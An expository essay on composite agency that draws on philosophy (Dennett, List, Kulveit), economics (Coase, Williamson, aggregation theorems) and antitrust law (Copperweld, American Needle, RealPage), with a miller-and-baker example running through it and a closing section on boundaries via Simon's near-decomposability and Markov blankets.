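# How several agents become one composite agent

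## What it means for several agents to become one

A composite agent is an agent whose parts are, or once were, agents themselves. The usual example is a firm, which buys, sells, sues and plans through people who have plans of their own. With firms, as with government departments, insect colonies and teams of AI programs, it sometimes makes sense to treat the whole as one agent, but at other times "the group wants" is only a loose way of talking about many separate wants. Philosophers, economists, biologists and AI researchers have all studied the difference.

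A miller and a baker work in the same town. The miller grinds wheat and sells flour to the baker at a price they haggle over every month. They keep separate books. When the harvest is poor, the miller asks for more, and the baker either pays or buys from a mill in the next valley. After some years, they combine their businesses into one firm, with one bank account, one order book for flour and bread, and one manager whom both have agreed to obey in business matters. The mill and the bakery still do the same work, but they no longer set a price for the flour, because the manager uses the order book to decide how much the bakery needs.

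An *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach goals, based on what it knows. A *bounded agent* has limited information, computing power and reach, and an observer can distinguish its inside from its outside. The miller is a bounded agent, whose computing power is limited to skill at arithmetic and an evening to use it. A *member* is an agent that is part of a larger agent, called the *composite agent*. Some authors write "subagent" for the member and "superagent", "collective agent" or "group agent" for the composite. *Merger* is the process by which several agents form one composite agent, whether or not the members remain agents.

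In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In the firm, the order book and the accounts record how things are, the founders' agreement sets out what the firm is for, and the manager's authority over mill and oven gives the firm the means to act. Before the merger, the miller and the baker each had such states and the capacity to act on them, but as a pair they had neither. The idea that such an organisation is an agent in its own right, in addition to its members, is familiar from writing on corporations. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard case.

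### The intentional stance as a working test

A definition in terms of inner states doesn't explain how to tell whether a firm has them. Many writers on groups borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Intentional Systems* (1971) defined a class of systems that people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares this method of prediction with two others.

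In the physical stance, the observer works out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the method fails if someone has tampered with the clock. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People predict each other this way all the time. It is also the practical way to predict a chess program, which will not take a knight if doing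 so would lose it a rook later.

A test for agency based on prediction might count everything as an agent. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because the description adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out the same problem in the mathematics, where any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally.

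A second worry is that agency then depends on the observer. Dennett replies that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They miss a real pattern if they do not also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market.

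The firm has patterns of this sort. If the order book shows three large weddings in June, an observer who takes the intentional stance towards the firm predicts that it will buy extra wheat by May. The prediction holds whether the manager writes to the farmer, sends the miller, or falls ill and leaves the job to a clerk. An observer who followed only the individuals would need details such as who was ill that week to make the same prediction.

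For Dennett, an observer working out what someone believes starts by assuming perfect rationality and memory, then revises downward because nobody has either. In some cases of confusion or self-deception, there is no fact about exactly what the person believes. If a confused person can still have beliefs, so can a firm whose two account books disagree.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, applies the test to wholes and parts at once. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents consisting of other agents, and looks for systems with at least two layers where it is useful to treat both as agents. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he says a system is an agent if its description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words,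 while a physical description would be enormously long. Kulveit offers this as a working criterion, and says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real composite agent from several agents who happen to be in the same place.

Even so, the test sorts many cases. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue between Kulveit and the language model Claude, Claude proposed that an ant colony and a corporation pass the test but a crowd in a shopping mall fails, and Kulveit accepted the distinction. List draws a similar line and adds some harder cases. He holds that workers on strike, or villagers who jointly provide a public good, act together and may share intentions, but that only the individuals are agents. A group can still be an agent when its members quarrel. The miller and the baker may fight for years over whether the firm should sell cakes, but the firm remains an agent as long as an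 observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does.

### What Kulveit asks of a theory

A test of this kind deals with one case at a time. Kulveit would like a mathematical theory, and *Hierarchical Agency* lists what it would have to provide. Above all, the whole and its parts should be objects of the same type, so that a composite agent can itself be part of a larger one and the theory need not treat only the agents at one level as real. The theory should also be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. Finally, its objects should represent intentionality, meaning something like beliefs and goals. Those goals may concern other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

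Requiring the composite to be the same type of thing as its parts rules out standard voting models. Suppose the miller and the baker vote on opening hours. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, describes two agents with preferences and a rule for combining them, and the result is a decision to open at six. That decision is not an agent, because it cannot notice that a rival has started opening at five or vote in the town's guild, while the firm can do both. Kulveit objects that voting models take in agents and produce something like a contract.

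Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a different shortcoming. It describes the miller haggling with the baker, or the firm haggling with farmers, but in each case the players are on the same level. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), Kulveit's group calls this "horizontal" game theory and asks for a "vertical" counterpart that would relate the firm to the miller inside it. A game with the firm and the miller as its two players would include the miller twice, once as a player and once as part of the other player, and the ordinary description of a game has no place to record that. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that models of how coalitions form do not address whether a coalition, once formed, is a unified agent.

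Kulveit's favourite hard case is a cult. The followers approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions (numerical scores for how much they want each outcome) would agree closely with what the cult wants, so an analyst comparing the two would find no conflict. Yet the followers have come to resemble robots that carry out a strategy for the cult's benefit. A theory that compares only what the members and the group want will miss this change.

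In 2024, Kulveit knew of no formalism that met all his requirements. Cartesian frames, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's method for dividing a world into an agent and its environment, represent actions well but contain no goals. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a brain perceives and acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. Kulveit thinks it comes closer to meeting his requirements because it expresses everything as one kind of thing, roughly beliefs. He compares the state of its mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. A newer attempt, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), represents each subagent in an AI model as a probability distribution and allows the construction to repeat at further levels.

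The requirement of one type may be too strong. A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency*, thinking of physics, warned that the rules can change completely between small and large scales, so a framework in which agents and subagents interact in the same way would get one of the scales wrong. Kulveit's wording allows for some of this, because two objects can both have beliefs and goals and still behave very differently, as a firm of two people and a state of fifty million presumably do.

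### Four conditions, each a matter of degree

The intentional stance can show that a group behaves as one agent without explaining how. In the case of the miller and the baker, four conditions explain much of this: the firm has a boundary, a shared memory, a control structure and common aims.

A boundary is the set of channels through which the inside of a system and its surroundings affect each other. The firm has one boundary around both the mill and the bakery, and its main channels are the farmers' deliveries and the shop counter.

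Shared memory is information that guides the whole group's later actions and does not depend on any one member staying. The order book is an example, since a new manager can open it and continue the work.

A control structure turns information into decisions for the whole and gets the members to carry them out. In the firm, it consists of the manager and the founders' agreement to obey the manager. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a similar arrangement in *Five elements of group agency* (2023), in which members go along with an authorised spokesperson.

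Common aims are goals that the group pursues across varied situations, not only in the current deal. The miller may want the firm to prosper to earn money and the baker to get bread, as long as both work towards that goal.

A group can meet any of these conditions partly. Each founder may keep a private account alongside the common one. The order book may leave out what only the baker knows about the oven, and the miller may obey the manager about deliveries but not repairs.

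Agency also seems to come in degrees. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes, reads the biologist Michael Levin as denying any sharp line between agents and other things. If we could score systems for agency, a system would have parts that score only slightly lower than it does, and those parts would have parts that score slightly lower again. The notes also record a suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo that a part should count as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds to its own position in the wider world in ways that serve its purposes. The baker meets this test but the oven's thermostat does not, although Dennett was willing, half in jest, to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs.

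### Members who remain and members who disappear

After the merger, the miller is still an agent. If the firm grows, the bakery may become a department with a head and a budget, and then an observer needs to consider both the firm and the department to predict what happens. The firm's plans explain how much flour the department gets, and the department head's ambitions explain how much it asked for. Members like these are *nested* in the whole.

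A merger can also *replace* its members with a successor. Suppose the mill runs on a small program that sets its grinding hours, and the bakery runs on one that orders flour as cheaply as it can. A programmer rewrites the two as a single scheduling program with one store of data and one objective, and deletes the old code. The new program may do everything the old ones did, but no part of it still looks for cheap flour on the bakery's behalf, and an observer who kept making predictions as if the old ordering program were still running would soon be wrong.

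Kulveit's test requires two useful layers, so only the nested case passes. The successor program came from agents but contains none. This difference affects almost every further question. For example, it makes sense to ask whether a department head can refuse an order, hide information or leave, but not whether the old ordering program can, because that program no longer exists.

Cults lie somewhere between the two. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes a whole that modifies and exploits its members so that they become less like agents while it becomes more like one. The followers still exist, but taking the intentional stance towards each of them is less useful than it used to be. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit also describes the reverse, in which so much agency passes down to the parts that the whole weakens or falls apart. He thinks one level can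 gain agency without the other losing it. In a family that works well, he says, the family has some agency of its own and each person can do more than they could alone.

### Whether the description earns its place

Kulveit extends the same picture to a single person. On this view, his wish to reduce the risks of advanced AI and his liking for good tea are parts of him that have desires. A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* objected that a human mind is very poorly modelled as a composite of agents, and that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter thought a mind can be described that way, but that the description is not very useful. They expected the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities to be similar, with separate components that have different capabilities and tendencies but are not agents.

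In that exchange, Kulveit expects such systems to be reasonably modelled as composites, as a human mind can be. He is claiming that the model is useful, not that there are little people in the head. A composite agent also need not be powerful or in charge. He gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency as a society, though not much.

Sceptics about groups accept that the members are agents but doubt that the group is one. On their view, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" may be shorthand for what its managers and shareholders intend. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups exist and offers an alternative to group agency, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. List argues against such scepticism that the best social science has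 to treat some organisations as agents. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of the Cold War model states the same way. He argues that if a description is indispensable for explaining what something does, we have a provisional reason to think the description is true.

Both disputes depend on whether the extra layer of agents helps predict anything. For minds this is unsettled, because a single agent whose goals compete for attention might behave the same way as a committee of small agents. For groups the answer varies. The wheat order for the June weddings is easier to predict from the firm's aims than from the habits of whoever sends it, so List's argument holds there. The individuals' plans already explain what the strikers do, and what the miller and the baker did when they only traded, so the sceptic is right in those cases.

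## Why trading partners are not yet one agent

Before they merged, the miller and the baker already coordinated quite well. When the harvest was poor, flour became more expensive, the baker baked fewer loaves, and the town used less wheat without anyone giving an order. Prices can coordinate millions of people in this way, even if they never meet. This makes it puzzling that firms exist at all, and suggests that the market itself might be a much larger composite agent.

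### What a firm adds to prices

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the usual account of how prices direct workers and materials does not fit the inside of a firm. In the market they move to wherever they fetch a higher price, but within a firm a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to. It is odd that anyone uses orders instead of prices if prices can coordinate production.

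Coase answered that using prices takes work. People have to find out what the prices are, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. A single long contract saves some of this work, but the buyer often can't foresee what he will need. The baker may know in October that he wants help all winter, but not whether the helper should knead dough or clear snow on a given morning. An employment contract therefore leaves the details open. In return for a wage, the helper agrees to obey the baker's directions "within certain limits", without which Coase says the contract would be voluntary slavery. The contract only has to state those limits.

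On this account, direction distinguishes a firm from a set of trades. The economist Frank Knight had instead emphasised that confident people guarantee the more timid a fixed income and direct their work in return. Coase objected that people are often guaranteed a payment without being directed. A carpenter who builds the baker a new counter for an agreed sum has a guaranteed payment, but the baker doesn't direct the carpentry.

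Coase also saw that direction comes in degrees. A weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and a room and get looms and yarn on credit, which made him something between an employee and a business. A department store could assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it.

Coase explained why firms exist but gave little guidance on which trades would end up inside them. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) gives most weight to *asset specificity*, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to use it for something else. Suppose the miller buys special stones to grind a very fine flour that only this baker wants. Before the purchase, the baker could choose among several mills and the miller among several bakers. Afterwards each depends on the other, and no contract can cover everything that might happen. If the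 baker's oven breaks, the miller may have to accept a lower price, because nobody else will buy the fine flour.

Williamson distinguishes two ways of adapting to such surprises. In *autonomous adaptation*, each party responds separately to a change in prices, as the baker does when flour becomes more expensive. In *coordinated adaptation*, several parties change their plans together, as when a new oven needs a different flour and the mill must change its stones in the same week. He predicts that people will buy standard goods in the market, but bring production under one owner when it relies on specialised assets and faces large disturbances. He reports that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of this theory by 2006, and that the results broadly support it.

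Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that the employer's authority is an illusion. An employer who tells a secretary to type a letter has no more power than a customer who tells a grocer which brand of tuna to hand over. If the secretary or the grocer refuses, the employer or the customer can only take their business elsewhere. Williamson's account of contract law suggests a reply. If a mill delivers bad flour to an independent baker, the baker can sue. If the same thing happens between two departments of one firm, the courts generally leave the dispute to the firm, which has the final say. The departments are therefore bound by the manager's decision in a way that the grocer and the customer are not.

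This arrangement has a drawback, which helps explain why the whole economy isn't one firm. Williamson argues that if a firm bought the mill, the parties couldn't enforce an agreement that the miller would run it exactly as before and the firm would step in only when coordination would help. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits away from the mill, while the miller has less reason to look after stones that now belong to someone else. So a merger adds coordination but also weakens the incentives that made the members careful traders.

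Herbert Simon thought that even this version made organisations look too much like markets. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) argued that modern economies should be called "organizational economies" rather than "market economies", since so much economic activity goes on inside organisations. He imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would report large green areas joined by red lines. Simon objected that theories built on contracts and self-interest leave out authority, coordination and *identification*, in which employees come to take the organisation's goals as their own. In his view, a baker's assistant who stays late before a wedding may do so because the bakery's reputation has come to matter to her, even if nobody will pay her for the extra hour.

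The miller and the baker each learned something about the other's situation from the price, but they had not agreed to follow a plan made for both, and neither needed to care how the other's business did. Employment or common ownership can bring people under one plan, and if they also come to identify with the organization, they share some of its aims.

### The case for treating the market as an agent

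The market may still be an agent of a less familiar kind. Suppose the town council caps the price of bread at half its usual level. Queues form before dawn, bakers make smaller loaves, and some secretly sell bread at the old price. If the council bans flour from the next valley, residents smuggle it in through relatives on the border. People say that the market "found another way", and this description lets an observer predict queues and side payments without knowing who lives in the town, much as an observer of the merged firm can predict the wheat order without knowing who will send it.

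There is also a mathematical argument that the market has a goal. In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market reaches an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities under standard assumptions: people take prices as given, every good they care about has a market, nobody's consumption directly affects anyone else, and each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before.

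The proof uses the extra utility, *m*, that a person would get from one more coin. If a loaf costs three coins, a person who has spent well gets about 3*m* of utility from the last loaf, since otherwise they would be better off spending more or less on bread. If each person's utility is multiplied by 1/*m*, the last loaf is worth three to everyone who buys bread, and the same holds for every other good at its own price. Moving a loaf from one person to another therefore can't raise the sum of these weighted utilities. A planner who wanted to maximise that sum, with 1/*m* as each person's weight, would choose the outcome that the market has already reached.

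This is the best argument that a market is an agent. It seems to give the market an aim and a reliable way to pursue it, and it explains why interference in one place leads to adjustment elsewhere.

The problem is that the weights depend on what people own. A coin usually adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, so the rich person gets a larger weight. In a case that economists often use, each person's utility is a weighted sum of logarithms, with weights adding up to one, and each person spends fixed shares of income on each good. A person's weight in the market's total then equals their income. If the miller has 40 coins and the baker 20, the market maximises a total in which the miller's utility counts twice as much as the baker's. If a fire then halves the miller's income, the two count equally. The fire has changed the supposed aim, whereas an ordinary agent that lost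 property would pursue the same aims with fewer means.

Describing the market's aim as dependent on who owns what at each moment adds little to a prediction of the market outcome, much like the desires that Dennett invented for his lectern. To find the weights in that aim, an analyst has to solve for the set at which everyone's spending matches their income, which is the same problem as finding the outcome. In John Harsanyi's theorem on group preferences, by contrast, the group has one set of preferences and the weights in its sum do not change.

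The queues and the smuggled flour show that a pattern survives interference, but the same is true of water that flows around a dam. Agency also requires aims that stay the same while circumstances change.

### Two consistent shoppers who make an inconsistent pair

Economists have a minimal test for stable aims called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, they should not buy the second when they can afford the first. A shopper who did both would have picked each basket over the other. Anyone with fixed tastes and a single best choice from each budget satisfies the axiom.

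The miller and the baker each have 30 coins to spend on cheese and wine. On one market day, cheese costs two coins and wine costs one. On the next, the prices are reversed. The table lists the amounts they buy, with cheese first.

| Prices of cheese and wine | Miller buys | Baker buys | Together | Cost of the joint basket at the other day's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 9 and 12 | 14 and 2 | 23 and 14 | 51 |
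| 1 and 2 | 2 and 14 | 12 and 9 | 14 and 23 | 51 |

The miller and the baker each pass the test. On the first day, the miller could have bought the second day's basket for 18 coins but preferred 9 cheeses and 12 bottles. On the second day, the first day's basket would have cost 33 coins, more than he had, so he never turned it down. For the baker, the days are reversed. She could have bought her first basket for 18 coins on the second day but chose something else, while her second basket would have cost 33 coins on the first day, more than she had.

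The pair fails because no single shopper with fixed tastes would buy as they do. Together they have 60 coins. On the first day they buy 23 cheeses and 14 bottles, though the basket they buy on the second day would have cost them only 51 coins. On the second day they buy that other basket, though the first would now have cost them only 51.

This happens because the change in prices moves purchasing power from one person to the other. When wine becomes expensive, the miller can no longer afford his old basket and cuts back sharply on cheese. The baker, who had been buying mostly cheese, can afford her old basket with 12 coins left over, and she spends heavily on wine. The pair's "tastes" are a mixture of both people's tastes that changes with prices.

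Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that perfectly consistent consumers can together produce almost any pattern of total demand. Their theorem is about *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to hold minus the amount they brought to market. Total excess demand has three properties that follow almost directly from the set-up. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double, because people's incomes double too. And its total value is always zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. So long as no price comes too close to zero, any pattern with these three properties can arise in some economy of such consumers, with no more consumers than goods.

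The theorem describes what can happen when tastes and possessions take any form, so it doesn't imply that every real market is erratic. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that total demand can be well behaved if incomes follow a suitable distribution, even when individual demand is not. But that regularity comes from the distribution of incomes, and it could disappear if the distribution changed.

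W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that a group's demand looks like one person's, however its members divide their income, if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra coin in the same way. Formally, the utility that person *i* can reach with income *m* at prices *p* must have the form *a<sub>i</sub>(p) + b(p)m*. The first term can differ from person to person, but *b(p)*, which governs the effect of extra income, must be the same for all. Taking a coin from the miller and giving it to the baker then lowers his purchases of each good by exactly as much as it raises hers, so at given prices their total demand depends only on their joint income. The condition is demanding, since poor households typically spend more of an extra coin on food than rich ones do. An observer could treat the total demand of a town that met it as one shopper's, but this would no longer be accurate if even a few newcomers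 spent extra income differently.

In 1956, Paul Samuelson found another route that is more relevant to mergers. He considered a family that keeps moving money among its members to maximise one measure of the whole family's welfare. Such a family buys as a single consistent shopper would, even if its members' tastes differ. If the miller and the baker pooled their money and followed such a rule, they would compensate whoever lost from a change in prices, and the inconsistency in the table would disappear. More trade between them would not remove it, because they would still lack an arrangement for making decisions for both.

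Macroeconomists nevertheless often model a whole economy as one *representative agent*. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that nothing in economic theory justifies assuming that a crowd of people who each maximise something will together act like one person who does. Even if such a model matches past data, it may wrongly predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy may also change how income is distributed. Kirman added that the representative agent can prefer one situation to another when every person it represents prefers the reverse. An economist who used the model to evaluate a new tax might then recommend something that everybody in the town would vote against.

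### How antitrust law counts actors

Courts applying Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, have had to decide whether they are dealing with one actor or several. The section forbids any "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade, and a conspiracy takes at least two actors. Two bakeries that agree on the price of a loaf break the law, but a manager who sets one price for two shops of the same bakery does not.

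The difficult cases involve companies that are legally separate. In 1972, the Copperweld Corporation bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal manager set up a competing business, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the company supplying the new business's tubing mill, and the supplier pulled out of the deal. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and the damages were trebled to about $7.5 million. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the verdict by five votes to three, holding that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

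Chief Justice Warren Burger compared the two companies to a team of horses with a single driver. He wrote that they had common objectives and that one "corporate consciousness" guided both. The jury had considered whether Regal had its own managers, records and bank accounts. The majority did not find these factors decisive, because the parent could take full control whenever the subsidiary stopped serving its interests. The same reasoning covers a company's officers and internal divisions, because an agreement among them does not bring together economic power that had previously served separate interests.

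The majority accepted that this leaves a gap. One large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller firms acting together, yet Section 1 applies only to the two smaller firms. The majority thought Congress had good reason to leave the gap, since judges would otherwise have to review every ordinary business decision. The purchase that makes two companies into one can still be challenged.

About 25 years later, the National Football League tried to use this reasoning for its 32 separately owned teams. Since 1963, the teams had marketed their names and logos through a joint company, National Football League Properties. In December 2000, the teams voted to let the company grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year licence to make headwear for all of them. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued. Two lower courts found that the league acted as one entity when it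 licensed logos. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned those decisions in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*.

Stevens asked whether the agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking" that would otherwise compete. The teams were such centres because each owned its trademarks and could have licensed them separately. To a hat maker, the Saints and the Colts were rival suppliers. This was still true though the teams had a joint company with its own management and shared most of its revenue equally, because each team voted on licences with its own profits in mind as well as the joint company's.

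The league also argued that no team can play football alone. Stevens answered that a nut and a bolt only work together, but an agreement between a nut manufacturer and a bolt manufacturer is still an agreement between two businesses. Likewise, the baker needs someone to grind the wheat and the miller needs someone to buy the flour, but their need for each other didn't make them one actor. The decision left open whether the exclusive licence was lawful, because cooperation between separate actors can be reasonable.

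Stevens wanted to protect competition, and he denied that he was asking whether the teams seem like one firm "in any metaphysical sense". His test differs from a test of agency. A subsidiary with its own managers and plans may well be an agent nested inside its parent, even though the law counts the two as one actor. A league that isn't a single actor for selling hats might still be one for scheduling games. But the judges did look for some of the same things as someone taking the intentional stance would, especially who decides and whose interests the decision serves.

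Dean Williamson (2006) observed in *Organization, Control and the Single Entity Defense in Antitrust*, a Justice Department discussion paper, that neither law nor economics has a precise concept of control. He suggested looking at *control rights*, meaning who has the right to make which decision. In one of his examples, two competing power stations each sign a long contract with the same electricity trader. The trader decides when both stations run and can veto either station's plans to expand. The trader alone therefore controls daily output, while two overlapping pairs, the trader with each station, control investment. Williamson found no obvious answer to how many centres of decision-making this makes.

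### Landlords who share pricing software

A similar dispute involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewals and expected occupancy. The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the suit in January 2025. They alleged that landlords who adopted the software were agreeing to align their pricing, and that rules called "guardrails" overrode the software's model in ways that tended to raise rents. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

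If the allegations are right, the landlords had some of the features of a single agent, but only in setting rents. The pooled lease data was a kind of shared memory. The software used it to recommend prices, which landlords could choose to accept automatically. Someone predicting next month's rents across a city might have done better by studying the software than by studying each landlord, but would have learned nothing from it about which landlord would buy another building or replace the boilers. Each landlord kept its own property and profits and could reject a recommendation, so common control was weak even over rents.

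The government's case depends on counting the landlords as several actors, because a single firm's internal pricing could not be a conspiracy under Section 1. The government alleges that separate businesses stopped setting rents independently while remaining separate in everything else.

The federal settlement, which the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, limits both the sharing of data and RealPage's control over rents. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate a rent. RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least a year old and doesn't come from active leases. It may not hinder landlords who want to override a recommendation. Each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will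 check compliance for three years.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved this settlement in 2026, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the decision to May. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) reported that ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit stayed out of the deal, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states urging the court to let their claims proceed. In a separate class action by renters, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling companies deny the allegations and the court has not decided who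 is right. These settlements therefore don't resolve whether landlords who share such software are acting together. Legislators have moved faster than the courts, with California and New York passing laws against rent-setting software in October 2025 and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle adopting their own bans.

### Cheaper transactions and the size of firms

If firms exist because using the market is expensive, they should shrink when trading becomes cheaper. AI agents may make it cheaper by searching for suppliers, comparing offers and negotiating contracts. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to create new problems, such as congestion when agents can send enquiries at almost no cost. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

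Coase had already seen why a new technology could make firms either larger or smaller. The telephone made it easier to manage distant workshops, which favours large firms, but it also made it easier to deal with outside suppliers. In a footnote, he concluded that an invention makes firms smaller if it reduces the cost of using the market by more than it reduces the cost of organising work within the firm. The same comparison applies to AI. A program that can negotiate with fifty flour mills in a minute makes it easier for the baker to buy from outside, while one that can keep track of fifty bakeries makes it easier for one manager to run them all. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), likewise treat the effect of AI agents on markets and organisations as an open question.

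Oliver Williamson's theory suggests that easier negotiation would matter least when one trading partner has bought equipment that is useful only for trading with the other. An AI agent could quickly find a miller a hundred new customers for ordinary flour. It would do much less for a miller who had bought stones to make one baker's special flour, because no other baker would want it. Easier bargaining might help those two settle their disputes, but each would still depend on the other, so they would still have a reason to put the mill and the bakery under one owner.

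## The boundary of a composite agent

Common ownership of the millstones and the oven doesn't determine which people and things an observer should count as part of the firm. The baker's assistant is clearly inside the firm and the farmers are clearly outside it. A carter who delivers for three businesses or a carpenter who spends a month refitting the shop is harder to place.

### Strong ties inside, weak ties across

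One way to find the boundary is to look at how much people interact. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) suggested charting who talks to whom and treating the dense clusters as the units of a society. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within units and weakly, though not negligibly, between them.

Suppose the firm now has six staff. Ann, Bob and Cat work at the mill, and Dan, Eve and Fay work at the bakery. The table shows how many messages each pair exchanges in a week.

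| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 30 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 30 | – | 35 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 25 | 35 | – | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 40 | 20 |
| Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | – | 30 |
| Fay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 30 | – |

An analyst who didn't know about the departments could find them from these numbers. There are 31 ways to divide six people into two groups, and for each one the analyst can count the messages that pass between the groups. The count is lowest when the mill is separated from the bakery, at nine messages a week. Every other division separates somebody from close colleagues, and the next lowest count is 51, when Fay is on her own.

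This rule needs a correction. If the firm hired a night watchman who sent two messages a week, the division with the fewest crossings would separate the watchman from everyone else. A better measure is the share of a group's messages that leave the group. That share is 9 out of 99 for both the mill and the bakery, but 100% for the watchman.

Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. In his table of heat flows, the entries for neighbouring cubicles are 100 within a room and 1 or 2 across a wall between rooms. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After some days, the whole building has one temperature. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process. Ando and Simon (1961) had shown in *Aggregation of Variables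 in Dynamic Systems* that, in general, a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems in the short run, and like a simpler system with one variable for each subsystem in the long run.

In the firm, a quarrel about the oven on Monday morning doesn't affect the mill that day. Over a season the mill does affect the bakery, but mostly through the amount of flour it sends, so an observer can ignore which miller said what to which baker.

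Near-decomposability explains why an observer can treat a department as a unit, but it can't show that two departments belong to one firm. The miller's and baker's people might have exchanged the same number of messages when the two were separate businesses haggling over flour.

### What a Markov blanket is

A message count also ignores whether the messages make any difference. A *Markov blanket* is a stricter kind of boundary, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s as a tool for statistical reasoning. It is a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help to predict the inside, or the other way round. If *s* stands for the outside, *z* for the inside and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

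*p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)*.

In this example, the harvest is the outside, the farmers' delivery is the blanket, and the number of loaves the bakery plans is the inside. Good and poor harvests are equally common. The delivery is short 80 per cent of the time after a poor harvest and 20 per cent after a good one. The bakery plans few loaves 90 per cent of the time when the delivery is short and 10 per cent when it is full.

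An observer who knows only that the harvest was poor expects few loaves with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After a good harvest the probability is 0.26, so the harvest gives information about the baking. But if the observer has seen a short delivery, the probability of few loaves is 0.9 whatever the harvest was like. Once the observer knows the delivery, the harvest gives no further information about the baking.

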